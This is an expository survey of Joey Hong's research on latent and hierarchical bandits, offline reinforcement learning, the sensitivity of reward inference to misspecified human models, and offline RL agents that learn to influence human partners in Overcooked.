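# Joey Hong's research on reward inference with imperfect human models and on offline reinforcement learning for language model agents

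## Early work on bandits and on learning from recorded data (2019 to 2022)

Joey Hong is a machine learning researcher who studies how computers can learn to make good decisions from records of past behaviour, much of it human. Most of his papers are about reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program chooses actions and tries to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. They address two difficulties. People rarely state what they want and often act imperfectly, so a program has to estimate their goals from what they do. Trying out actions on real people is slow, expensive or risky, so the program often has to learn from data produced by someone else's decisions. The early papers study simple versions of both problems, using film recommendations, simulated robots and Atari games as test cases. Later papers study language models and human partners whose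 type is hidden.

Hong graduated from Caltech, where he worked with Yisong Yue. In 2019 he published *Rules of the Road*, a paper with Benjamin Sapp and James Philbin on predicting driving behaviour with a convolutional neural network. He then joined Google Research as an AI resident, where he worked on bandit problems and on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. He later moved to the University of California, Berkeley. His homepage in February 2026 described him as a PhD student advised by Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine. The homepage lists some conference papers a year too early; the later dates are in ML Anthology, an index of proceedings.

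### Bandits with a hidden type

A bandit problem is the simplest setting in which a program must learn by acting. In each round, the program picks one of several actions and receives a partly random reward, but learns nothing directly about the other actions. For example, a website might choose which advertisement to show, with a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. It can explore by showing a little-tried advertisement to find out how good it is, or exploit by showing the one that has done best so far. The usual measure of failure is regret, which is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action.

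Starting from nothing with every new user wastes rounds, because users resemble one another. Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Bandits Revisited*, assumed that each user has one of a small set of hidden types, which stays fixed during a session. Past interaction data provide a model of each action's average reward for each type, so the program only has to identify the current user's type. After each reward, it updates the probability of each type by Bayes' rule, multiplying it by the probability of the observed reward under that type and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

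Suppose there are two types of viewer. Type A clicks on a suggested comedy with probability 0.8 and on a documentary with probability 0.2; type B does so with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. The program starts by assigning each type a probability of 0.5, suggests a comedy and gets a click. The weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for A and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for B, so the probability of A rises to 0.40/0.55, or about 0.73. If the viewer then ignores a second comedy, the probability of A falls to 0.43. The first click also lowered the expected click rate for a documentary from 0.45 to about 0.34, even though the program had not suggested one.

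One version of the algorithm chooses actions by Thompson sampling. It draws a type at random according to the current probabilities and takes the best action for that type, so after the click above it would suggest a comedy 73% of the time. Another version keeps a list of the types still consistent with the rewards so far and takes the action with the highest predicted reward under any of them.

Since every reward bears on every action, the cost of learning depends on the number of types, which can be far smaller than the number of actions. With an accurate model, Hong and colleagues proved that regret over $n$ rounds is at most

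$$3|\mathcal{S}| + 2\sigma\sqrt{6\,|\mathcal{S}|\,n\log n},$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of types and $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. Without this structure, the worst-case regret for $K$ independent actions grows at least like $\sqrt{Kn}$. For 500 films and 5 types the saving is roughly a factor of 10, leaving aside constants and logarithms.

If the model's averages can be off by as much as $\varepsilon$, the guarantee's bound gains a term $2n\varepsilon$, which grows with every round. The paper addresses this by keeping a joint probability distribution over the user's type and the model's parameters, so that rewards can be used to correct the model as well as identify the user. In simulations with 10 actions and 5 types, the algorithms that treated the model as exact did well when its errors were small. When the errors were larger, the worst tenth of their runs went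 worse than those of ordinary bandit algorithms, which used no model. The Thompson sampler that allowed for model error beat both. It also did best on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, with 1,353 users grouped into five clusters, though the users' responses were simulated from a completed table of ratings rather than collected live. *Latent Order Bandits* (2026) continues this line of work but describes each type by a partial order over the actions and a set of valid reward averages.

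A handful of discrete types is a crude way to represent similarities between users. *Hierarchical Bayesian Bandits* (Hong, Kveton, Manzil Zaheer and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, 2021; AISTATS 2022) instead gave each task, such as serving one user, its own parameters, drawn from a common distribution whose centre is unknown. Data from any user then improve the estimate of the centre, which gives a better starting point for the others. For $m$ tasks with $n$ interactions each, the regret bound has a part that grows like $m\sqrt{n}$, for learning the individual tasks, and a part that grows like $\sqrt{mn}$, for learning the shared centre. Per task, the second part shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it becomes negligible with many tasks. The first part remains even if the algorithm is given the centre at the start. In a synthetic test with 10 tasks, the method beat Thompson sampling without sharing, and it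 came close to a version given the true centre when the initial uncertainty about the centre was small. *Deep Hierarchy in Bandits* (2022), by the same four researchers and Sumeet Katariya, extended the idea to trees with several levels. In one example, where $K$ actions are the leaves of a tree that branches $b$ ways, the hierarchy cuts the regret bound by a factor of $\sqrt{\log_b K}$.

### Sequences of actions and fixed data

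An action in these bandit problems has no effect on what comes next. In driving or conversation it does, and this calls for the full apparatus of reinforcement learning. A state describes the current situation. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Q-values satisfy the Bellman recursion,

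$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right],$$

in which $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The effective horizon $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ says roughly how many steps ahead matter: 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. Q-learning looks for the best policy by replacing the average over next actions with a maximum, so that each state inherits the value of the best continuation.

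Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) learns from a fixed set of recorded interactions, without the new trials that ordinary reinforcement learning collects between updates. Kumar (2023), in the Berkeley dissertation *Reinforcement Learning from Static Datasets*, argues that this is useful because collecting new experience by trial and error is expensive in drug design and dangerous in driving or healthcare. Kumar adds that simulators work poorly for things that are hard to model, such as interaction between people and robots.

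Offline reinforcement learning is attractive because it can produce a policy that does better than any single recorded episode. For example, one episode might go from A to B to a dead end, with reward 0, and another from C to B to the goal, with reward 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the move from B to the goal is worth 1, so the recursion gives the move from A to B a value of 0.9. The resulting policy goes from A through B to the goal, a route that neither episode contains. Combining parts of different episodes like this is called stitching. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions, would go from B to the dead end half the time. Discarding the failed episode first would not help, because only that episode shows what to do at A.

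Taking the maximum is risky because some estimates will be too high by accident among actions that the records seldom or never contain. The maximum selects those estimates, and the recursion passes the error back to earlier states. An online program would try the action and correct the estimate after a poor result, but an offline program can't. The mismatch between the data and the situations the learned policy gets into is called distribution shift.

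A common answer is pessimism: deliberately estimate low wherever the data are thin. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Aviral Kumar, Aurick Zhou, George Tucker and Levine introduced in 2020, does it with a penalty during training. Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give its objective, apart from an extra regulariser on the policy, as minimising over $Q$

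$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(Q - \hat{\mathcal{B}}^*\hat{Q}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the data, $\pi$ is a policy that favours actions with high current estimates and $\hat{\mathcal{B}}^*\hat{Q}$ is the right-hand side of the recursion, computed from the data with the previous round's estimates. The first term pushes values down for the actions that look best and up for the actions in the records, so an action keeps a high value only if the data support it. The second term holds the values to the recursion. The number $\alpha$ fixes how pessimistic the result is, and somebody has to choose it before training.

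### When imitation is not enough

Behavioral cloning, which copies the actions in the recorded data, is a simpler alternative to offline RL when those data come from an expert. Published comparisons of the two methods had given mixed results. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022), Kumar, Hong, Anikait Singh and Levine asked under what conditions offline RL outperforms cloning, even with expert data. Kumar and Hong contributed equally.

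Their analysis describes the data by a single number, $C^*$: the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a state and action and how often the data contain them. Data from the optimal policy itself give $C^* = 1$, and poorer coverage gives a larger number. They also assume that the total reward of any episode is at most 1, which fits tasks that end in success or failure. With $N$ recorded transitions and $|\mathcal{S}|$ states (here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of situations, where earlier it was the set of types), and leaving out logarithmic factors, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

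$$\text{cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}, \qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal{S}|H}{N}.$$

The first term in the cloning bound does not contain $N$, so more data of the same kind will not reduce it. At a horizon of 100 and $C^* = 1.01$, that term is 0.5, half of the largest possible reward. The offline RL bound goes to zero as data accumulate. With perfect expert data, however, cloning's first term vanishes and its bound becomes the lower of the two. Kumar and colleagues show that no algorithm can improve on the remaining term without further assumptions, because all of the loss comes from states that do not appear in the data.

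Perfect data are rare, though, because human experts make mistakes. Even a flawless expert's data fall short of $C^* = 1$ if the program starts from different states than the expert did. For nearly expert data, the paper's argument depends on how often the program encounters critical states. In a non-critical state, many actions are almost as good as the best one. For example, a robot arm still far from an object can approach it in many ways. Passing through a narrow doorway or closing the gripper is critical because few actions work well. Rewards let offline RL settle on any good-enough action in non-critical states, whereas cloning is trained to reproduce the expert's particular choices everywhere. If critical states take up no more than a fraction $1/H$ of the time, about one step per effective horizon, a form of offline RL does at least as well as cloning. The proof requires data that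 cover every state and action, which is a demanding requirement for expert demonstrations.

The bolder result is that offline RL with imperfect demonstrations can have a shortfall that grows like $\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the horizon, against $H$ for cloning with the same quantity of expert data. This requires the records to put enough weight on the states the optimal policy visits. The intuition is that recorded mistakes provide information about what to avoid that perfect demonstrations lack. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the constants that yield $\sqrt{H}$ also cancel $N$ from the leading term, and $\sqrt{H}$ is at least 1, the largest shortfall the paper's reward condition permits. The bound therefore describes how difficulty scales with the horizon but guarantees little about performance on any given task, so the practical claim depends on the experiments.

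In the simulated robot tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside. In the harder versions, it first had to clear an obstruction. Each dataset held 5,000 episodes, either successful runs of a scripted expert or runs of a noisy version of the same script, which often failed.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
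| Close upper drawer, open lower, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move object away, open drawer, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Replacing expert data with noisy data made far more difference than replacing cloning with CQL. The paper does not report results for cloning on the noisy robot data, but its theory suggests cloning should do even worse there.

Results on other tasks were more mixed. With human demonstrations for a simulated robotic hand, tuned CQL beat cloning at hammering (78.1% against 71.0%), was about level at twirling a pen, and did worse at opening a door (79.1% against 86.3%). Neither method ever relocated a ball. In a medium-sized maze, the two were close when the data started where the test did, but tuned CQL did better, 67.0% to 55.2%, when the recorded starting points varied. In a large maze, both nearly always failed. With default settings, CQL was mostly level with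 cloning or worse. Its gains came after adjusting regularisation and choosing when to stop training, using only the recorded data. Cloning's scores came from its best checkpoint, which worked in its favour.

Kumar and colleagues also tested an intermediate method on seven Atari games, which estimates Q-values for the policy that produced the data and then improves on that policy once. In theory, this method should fall short where good play requires stitching, because one step of improvement cannot propagate a distant reward back through many choices. On noisy data, CQL outscored it in five of the seven games, including Asterix (158 to 30), but scored lower in Pong and Q\*bert.

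### Choosing the degree of pessimism later

CQL leaves its user with an awkward choice. Too little pessimism and the policy chases errors; too much and it sticks to the most common behaviour in the data. The 2022 paper by Hong, Kumar and Levine, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023, postpones the choice until the policy is in use. The method, confidence-conditioned value learning (CCVL), learns a Q-value with an extra input $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

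$$Q(s,a,\delta) = \sup\{q : \Pr[Q^*(s,a) \ge q] \ge 1-\delta\}.$$

In words, it is the highest number that the true optimal value reaches or exceeds with probability at least $1-\delta$, given the uncertainty from having only a finite sample of data. A smaller $\delta$ gives a more cautious estimate. Suppose a well-recorded route has a value of 5.0 at $\delta = 0.05$ and 5.5 at $\delta = 0.5$, while a rarely recorded shortcut has values of 1 and 8. An agent using the same trained network would then take the route at $\delta = 0.05$ and the shortcut at $\delta = 0.5$.

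The basic version of the training rule subtracts a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the data contain action $a$ in state $s$. With a hundred times as many records of that action in that state, the penalty is ten times smaller. Reliable counts are hard to get with neural networks, so the version that Hong and colleagues tested uses a CQL-style penalty, weighted by an estimate of how often each state occurs. They proved that, at the stated confidence, the first version gives valid lower bounds on the values of individual actions and the second gives valid lower bounds on the values of states. The proofs cover problems small enough to store in a table, and the paper leaves open whether they extend to neural networks.

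At test time the program keeps a probability distribution over values of $\delta$, much as the latent bandit keeps one over user types. After each step it checks how well the Q-values at each level agree with the reward and next state that followed, and shifts towards the levels that agree best. (The formula as printed gives more weight to larger disagreement, which is presumably a slip, since the paper treats it as a stand-in for a likelihood and picks its fixed level by least disagreement.) In a small grid maze where moves went astray 30% of the time in training but only 15% in testing, CQL with strong pessimism kept to the long, safe path that was common in the data. CCVL became less pessimistic over ten test episodes and found the short path.

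The Atari test was harder. It used 17 games and three datasets taken from the training history of an earlier game-playing program. On the scale below, random play scores 0 and a standard deep Q-learning agent scores 100. REM is a competing offline method that trains on random mixtures of several value estimates.

| Data | REM | CQL | CCVL, fixed $\delta$ | CCVL, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sample | 16.5 | 56.9 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
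| 5% sample | 60.2 | 105.7 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
| First 10% of training | 73.8 | 65.8 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

The adaptive version led on all three, but its lead over CQL on the first two was only 2 to 4 points, and Hong and colleagues call the average improvement small. In the fixed $\delta$ column, the method scores about the same as CQL, so the gain seems to come from changing $\delta$ during play. But adaptation alone was not enough. An adaptive ensemble whose members were all about equally pessimistic scored only 15.2 on the 1% sample, though it reached 75.3 on the early-training data.

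Another variant learns both upper and lower bounds, so that a policy can explore promising actions once it can collect new data. After offline training on the 1% sample and a short period of online play, it scored highest in four of five games. In Asterix, its score rose from 25.9 to 159.5, while CQL's rose from 18.6 to 52.7.

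## Inferring what people want with a wrong model of how they act (2022 and the replies)

The methods above learn from records that include rewards. Records of human behaviour usually show only what a person did, so a program has to work out the reward from the actions, which is called reward inference or inverse reinforcement learning. This depends on a human model, an assumption about how a person's actions follow from what they want. For example, if a novice crashes a simulated spacecraft to the left of the landing pad, a program could conclude that the novice was aiming there or that the novice misjudged gravity, depending on its human model.

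The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality: people choose better actions more often, but not always. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its Q-value:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best action. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99% of the time at $\beta = 5$. The model allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, such as always underestimating a risk.

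Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much this omission can harm reward inference. They simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness or an exaggerated sense of control over chance events, and compared inference under right and wrong models of those people. Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess about the reward. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did better than the Boltzmann assumption.

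Chan and colleagues also found that biased people can reveal more about their goals than rational ones, provided the program models the bias correctly. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whichever reward they had. Their behaviour revealed 0.004 units of information about the reward, out of the 1.386 needed to identify it exactly. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead revealed 0.696, because those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake.

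No human model is perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one yields a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that a small error in the model can in principle cause a large error in the inferred reward, but that under certain assumptions the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the model. The ICLR conference selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2023 and listed it in its top 5%.

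### Measuring the two errors

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by a list of numerical parameters $\theta$, such as the value of reaching a goal. The true human policy $\pi^*(a\mid s;\theta)$ is the probability that a person with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The assumed policy $\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\theta)$ is the program's model of this probability, usually a Boltzmann-rational one. The program is given only states and actions. It estimates the person's actual parameters $\theta^*$ by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters $\tilde\theta$ under which its model gives the recorded actions the highest probability.

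The error in the human model is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If a person turns left 80% of the time and the model predicts 70%, the divergence is about 0.026. Hong and colleagues use two versions. The worst-case divergence is the largest value over all states and all possible $\theta$, so if it is small, the model is nearly right everywhere. The weighted divergence is computed only for the true $\theta^*$ and averaged over the states the person visits.

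Hong and colleagues measure the error in the inferred reward as the squared distance $\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. They chose this over measuring how badly a robot would perform with the inferred reward because the robot may end up in an unfamiliar environment, and in some environments a tiny error in the reward causes a large loss.

### How a tiny error can ruin the estimate

The negative result applies to problems with continuous actions. The paper illustrates it with a bandit in which the person picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and gets reward $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$. When $\theta$ is near 0, low numbers pay best; when it is near 1, high numbers do. Suppose the data consist of a single choice, $a = 0.99$. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer a $\theta$ close to 1. (The paper uses $a = 1$, but there its formula gives a reward of 0 for every $\theta$ below 1, so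 a number just under 1 makes the point better.)

Now suppose that the true human is Boltzmann-rational, except that when $\theta$ is below 0.001, the person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.99. Under the correct model, the recorded choice is overwhelming evidence that $\theta$ is near 0, so the program's estimate is wrong by almost the whole range. Yet the human model is almost perfect. If the interval is $10^{-15}$ wide, then even when $\theta$ is below 0.001, the person picks a number in it less than once in a million choices, and the KL divergence is about 0.00001.

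The general theorem covers any continuous-action problem, any dataset and any assumed model. For any worst-case divergence, however small, some true human policy is that close to the model but makes the inferred reward badly wrong. Every recorded action is also the single most likely one under that policy. In the theorem, the squared error is more than half the largest possible squared distance between two parameter settings. The argument supports only a quarter, because an estimate in the middle of a range can't be off by more than half the range's width, but that is still a large error.

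Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial because it places the quirk exactly on the actions in the data. The condition that each action be the most likely one is also weaker than it sounds, because with continuous actions a point can have the highest probability density even if the person almost never chooses anything near it. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for all possible humans, but gives little reason to expect such a failure with a real person.

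### When the error stays in proportion

The positive result requires the policies to be strongly log-concave in $\theta$. This means that a graph of the log-probability of an action against $\theta$ curves downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some $c > 0$. Under this assumption, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\right],$$

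where the average on the right is over the states the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

With unlimited data, the proof is short. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's actions, and let $K(\theta)$ be the average KL divergence from the person's actual behaviour to the model's prediction for $\theta$. The estimate $\tilde\theta$ is at the peak of $\ell$. Because $\ell$ has curvature of at least $c$, moving a distance $d$ from the peak lowers it by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}d^2$. Hence

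$$\tfrac{c}{2}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \ell(\tilde\theta)-\ell(\theta^*) \;=\; K(\theta^*)-K(\tilde\theta) \;\le\; K(\theta^*).$$

The equality holds because $\ell(\theta)$ and $-K(\theta)$ differ only by a quantity that does not depend on $\theta$. The last step drops $K(\tilde\theta)$, which is a KL divergence and so can't be negative. Multiplying by $2/c$ gives the theorem.

Suppose that a person's actions follow a normal distribution with mean $k\theta$ and variance 1, where $\theta$ represents what the person wants and $k$ measures how strongly their behaviour responds to it. Suppose also that the model wrongly adds 0.1 to the mean. The KL divergence is $0.1^2/2 = 0.005$ for any value of $k$. To match the observed average, the program has to lower its estimate of $\theta$ by $0.1/k$, so the squared error is 0.01 for $k = 1$ but 1 for $k = 0.1$. Both errors equal the theorem's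 bound, since $c = k^2$. When $k$ is small, a slight error in the model looks the same as a large difference in preferences. The far-sighted drivers in the work by Chan and colleagues are an extreme case, because they drove much the same under all four rewards.

The proof in the paper's appendix ends differently, and its last step does not hold. It subtracts the average of $\log\big(\pi^*(a\mid s;\tilde\theta)/\tilde\pi(a\mid s;\tilde\theta)\big)$, treats this as a KL divergence and drops it as non-negative. The average can be negative, because the actions come from a person with parameters $\theta^*$, and it is a KL divergence only if they come from a person with parameters $\tilde\theta$. In the normal example it is −0.005. The shorter proof avoids this problem and requires log-concavity only of the assumed model, while the paper also requires it of the true human. This helps in practice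 because researchers can inspect their own model but not the process that produces human behaviour. With limited data, sampling noise adds to the error even if the model is perfect. The paper excludes this noise by defining $\theta^*$ as the best fit of the correct model to the dataset.

How often log-concavity holds is less clear. Hong and colleagues explain it as meaning that once an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it should not become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. They give a simple example that violates this, a 3×3 grid where going up from the centre is the best move when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. A near-optimal policy gives "up" a weight of $\exp(\max(\theta, 10-\theta))$, which is high at both ends of the range and low in the middle. Seeing someone go up therefore fits two widely separated values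 of $\theta$, and a small error in the model can switch the program's estimate from one to the other. The assumption as printed also requires curvature in every state, which fails wherever the person's action has nothing to do with the reward. The shorter proof needs curvature only on average over the states visited.

### Particular biases

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two common biases. Suppose the human and the model both choose noisily according to their Q-values but compute them differently. If they disagree about the dynamics, meaning the chances of each next state, the weighted divergence is at most

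$$\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\Delta_P$ the largest total difference between their probabilities for the next state. For a myopic person, who discounts the future by $\gamma^*$ where the model assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the bound is

$$\frac{2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|.$$

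Both bounds go to zero as the bias does, but they are too large to be useful. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discounts of 0.98 and 0.97, the myopia bound is about 167. Even a model that assigned a probability of one in a million to every action the person takes would have a divergence of at most 14.

The experiments therefore have to show how large the errors are in practice. Hong and colleagues began with three small gridworlds in which an agent can walk past lava to a goal worth $\theta$ or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray. The true $\theta$ was 3, and the program chose among 64 values between 1 and 4. Simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping headed for the goal even when the waypoint was much safer, while myopic people settled for the waypoint. In all three grids, small divergences came with small reward errors,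 and the reward error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. For example, the same mistake about slipping caused a larger reward error in one grid than in the others, and it also caused a larger divergence there.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. $\theta$ was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged the effect of the engines, and others were still learning the game. Hong and colleagues simulated the learners by stopping a policy's training early.

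They then collected games from 10 people and trained a single policy on those games by behavioural cloning. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues treated the cloned policy as the true human and gradually improved the human model by mixing in more of that policy. A model identical to the human policy has to recover the right reward, so the informative result is that the reward error fell as the model improved towards that point, with no sign of a small model error causing a very bad estimate.

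These results are encouraging but narrow. Every reward in the experiments had one unknown number, within a known range. A program that has to infer how someone trades off speed, safety and comfort can go wrong in many more ways. The experiments also did not measure $c$, so they show that the two errors moved together but not that log-concavity was the reason.

### Skalse and Abate's objections

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate of Oxford reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They criticise Hong and colleagues' measure of distance between rewards, their assumption that a single reward fits the data best, and their reliance on log-concavity, which Skalse and Abate consider opaque and mostly unexamined. In their own paper, Hong and colleagues had already called the single-reward assumption "rather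 strong", recommended better measures of reward similarity for future work, and warned that relying on the bound when log-concavity fails could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone noticing.

The ordinary distance between two reward functions doesn't show how differently they rank policies. Multiplying every reward by 100 greatly changes the numbers but not the ranking. Conversely, a reward function with tiny values is very close to its own negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure called STARC, which removes differences that can't affect the ranking, rescales both rewards to the same size and then compares them. A STARC distance of 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the reverse ranking, and about 0.5 means the rewards are almost unrelated.

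The choice of measure changes which modelling errors count as harmful. If a person's $\beta$ is twice what a Boltzmann model assumes, the program infers rewards that are twice as large as the true ones. This can be a serious error when measured by squared distance, but it is no error when measured by the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had shown that the Boltzmann model is robust to any mistake about $\beta$ by the ranking measure.

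The 2024 paper proves that if the assumed discount differs at all from the person's, there is no guarantee of a STARC distance below 0.5. This holds for all the standard human models, in any environment where actions make a difference. An equally strong result holds for mistakes about the dynamics.

A three-state example from the paper, with numbers added, shows why. A person can go straight to a destination for a reward of 1 or take a two-step detour. Under reward A, both steps of the detour give 0. Under reward B, the first gives -196 and the second gives 200. A person with a discount of 0.98 values the detour under B at $-196 + 0.98 \times 200 = 0$, the same as under A, and so acts the same way under both. With a discount of 0.99, the detour is worth 2 under B, more than the direct route's 1. An observer who assumes 0.99 can therefore infer A when the truth is B, even though at that discount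 the direct route is better under A and the detour is better under B. However small the error in the discount, large enough rewards on the detour can cause the same mistake.

This result is compatible with the myopia bound, under which a small discount error does little damage, because the two results cover different sets of rewards. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including those that shift reward between earlier and later steps without affecting the person's behaviour. The log-likelihood is flat in the direction of such a shift, so $c = 0$ and the factor $2/c$ is infinite. Hong and colleagues assume that there are no flat directions. In their gridworlds, only the value of the goal was unknown, so the program could not have explained the behaviour by inferring a penalty at one step and a reward later.

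Skalse and Abate recognise this in a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They note that if only one transition can carry a reward, no two candidate rewards differ by such a shift, and a human model may then tolerate some error in the discount. It may also tolerate some error in the dynamics if rewards depend only on the state and action, as they do in the paper by Hong and colleagues, and not on the next state. Assumptions about the person's true reward are not enough by themselves; the program must also limit which rewards it can infer.

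The disagreement is thus about whether a short list of parameters, chosen in advance, can describe what a person wants. This is plausible for the position of a landing pad but much less so for human values in general, which Hong and colleagues give as a main reason for studying reward inference. A richer set of candidate rewards is more likely to include the true one, but also more likely to contain flat or nearly flat directions.

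### Later work

One response is to stop assuming a human model. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) cite the negative theorem of Hong and colleagues as evidence that reward inference is brittle. They train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. They prove that, with enough data, this method is as accurate as the behaviour allows, however irrational the people are. It came close to the highest possible score on an earlier benchmark of suboptimal behaviour and also worked on simulated robot tasks.

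The method requires people to behave the same way in training and in use, and the true rewards for the training examples must be known. An experimenter can supply these rewards by assigning people a task. But Chan and colleagues had already pointed out that, to learn what people want in their own lives, the experimenter would have to infer the rewards from behaviour or reports that may be biased.

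Others have kept the human model but changed what it covers or which data it uses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the reward of someone who is still learning, a case that Hong and colleagues had only simulated. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) address reward differences that have no effect on behaviour in one environment but may affect it in another. Their program requests the next demonstration in the environment expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally useful reward.

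Villin and colleagues measure error by the performance lost when a policy uses the inferred reward, which avoids the objection to comparing parameters. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their main guarantee is that the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds, but this also assumes that the expert follows the model exactly. For other experts, the bound has an extra term proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour, and more demonstrations do not remove it.

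## Learning to influence people and to hold goal-directed conversations (2023 to 2024)

Reward inference methods learn from a person's behaviour, but a program that works alongside someone also changes that behaviour. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2023) asked whether a program trained only on recordings of people working together could use this influence to help its partner do better. In this setting, the reward is known, but the partner's response to the program is not.

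### Finding a strategy that nobody had used

The test was a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players share a kitchen. They put three ingredients in a pot, let the soup cook, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. A player can move in four directions, stand still or interact with the object in front of them. Players can't send messages, so one can only guide the other by moving around or moving things.

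Suppose the team earns double points when the human delivers the soup, and only the program knows this. The program could leave a plate on the counter next to the human to get them to deliver it. Hong and colleagues checked that nobody in their recordings had used this strategy, but some players had picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter, and others had picked up a nearby plate and served soup with it.

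Offline RL can stitch these parts together because they share a state, a plate lying within the partner's reach. Suppose a 40-point delivery usually comes ten steps after that state. With the paper's discount of 0.99, the state is worth $40 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about 36 points. The Bellman recursion passes most of that value back to putting the plate there, even if nobody used the plate in the game where that happened.

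The method needs no separate human model, because the partner's reactions are part of how one state leads to the next. It does need varied recordings, and *Overcooked* is simple enough that people usually choose sensible tasks, so Hong and colleagues deliberately created some confusion. Pairs of people played 20 games under the normal rules. In 5 more, one player got a small bonus for moving ingredients to counters, and the other did not know about it. The researchers then recalculated the rewards to fit the task they wanted the agent to learn and trained the agent with conservative Q-learning.

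They tested it on two tasks with changed rewards. The team earned double points in one task if the human delivered the soup, and in the other if the soup had tomatoes and no onions. The human partners didn't know either rule. One competing agent imitated all the recordings, another imitated only the ten highest-scoring ones, and a third used no human data and learned by playing with a copy of itself.

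Ten people played with the agents, with 30 games for each method and layout. According to Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game*, teams with the offline RL agent averaged 220 points when the human's deliveries counted double, about 50% more than the next best method. In the tomato task, these teams averaged 165 points, about twice as many as the other teams.

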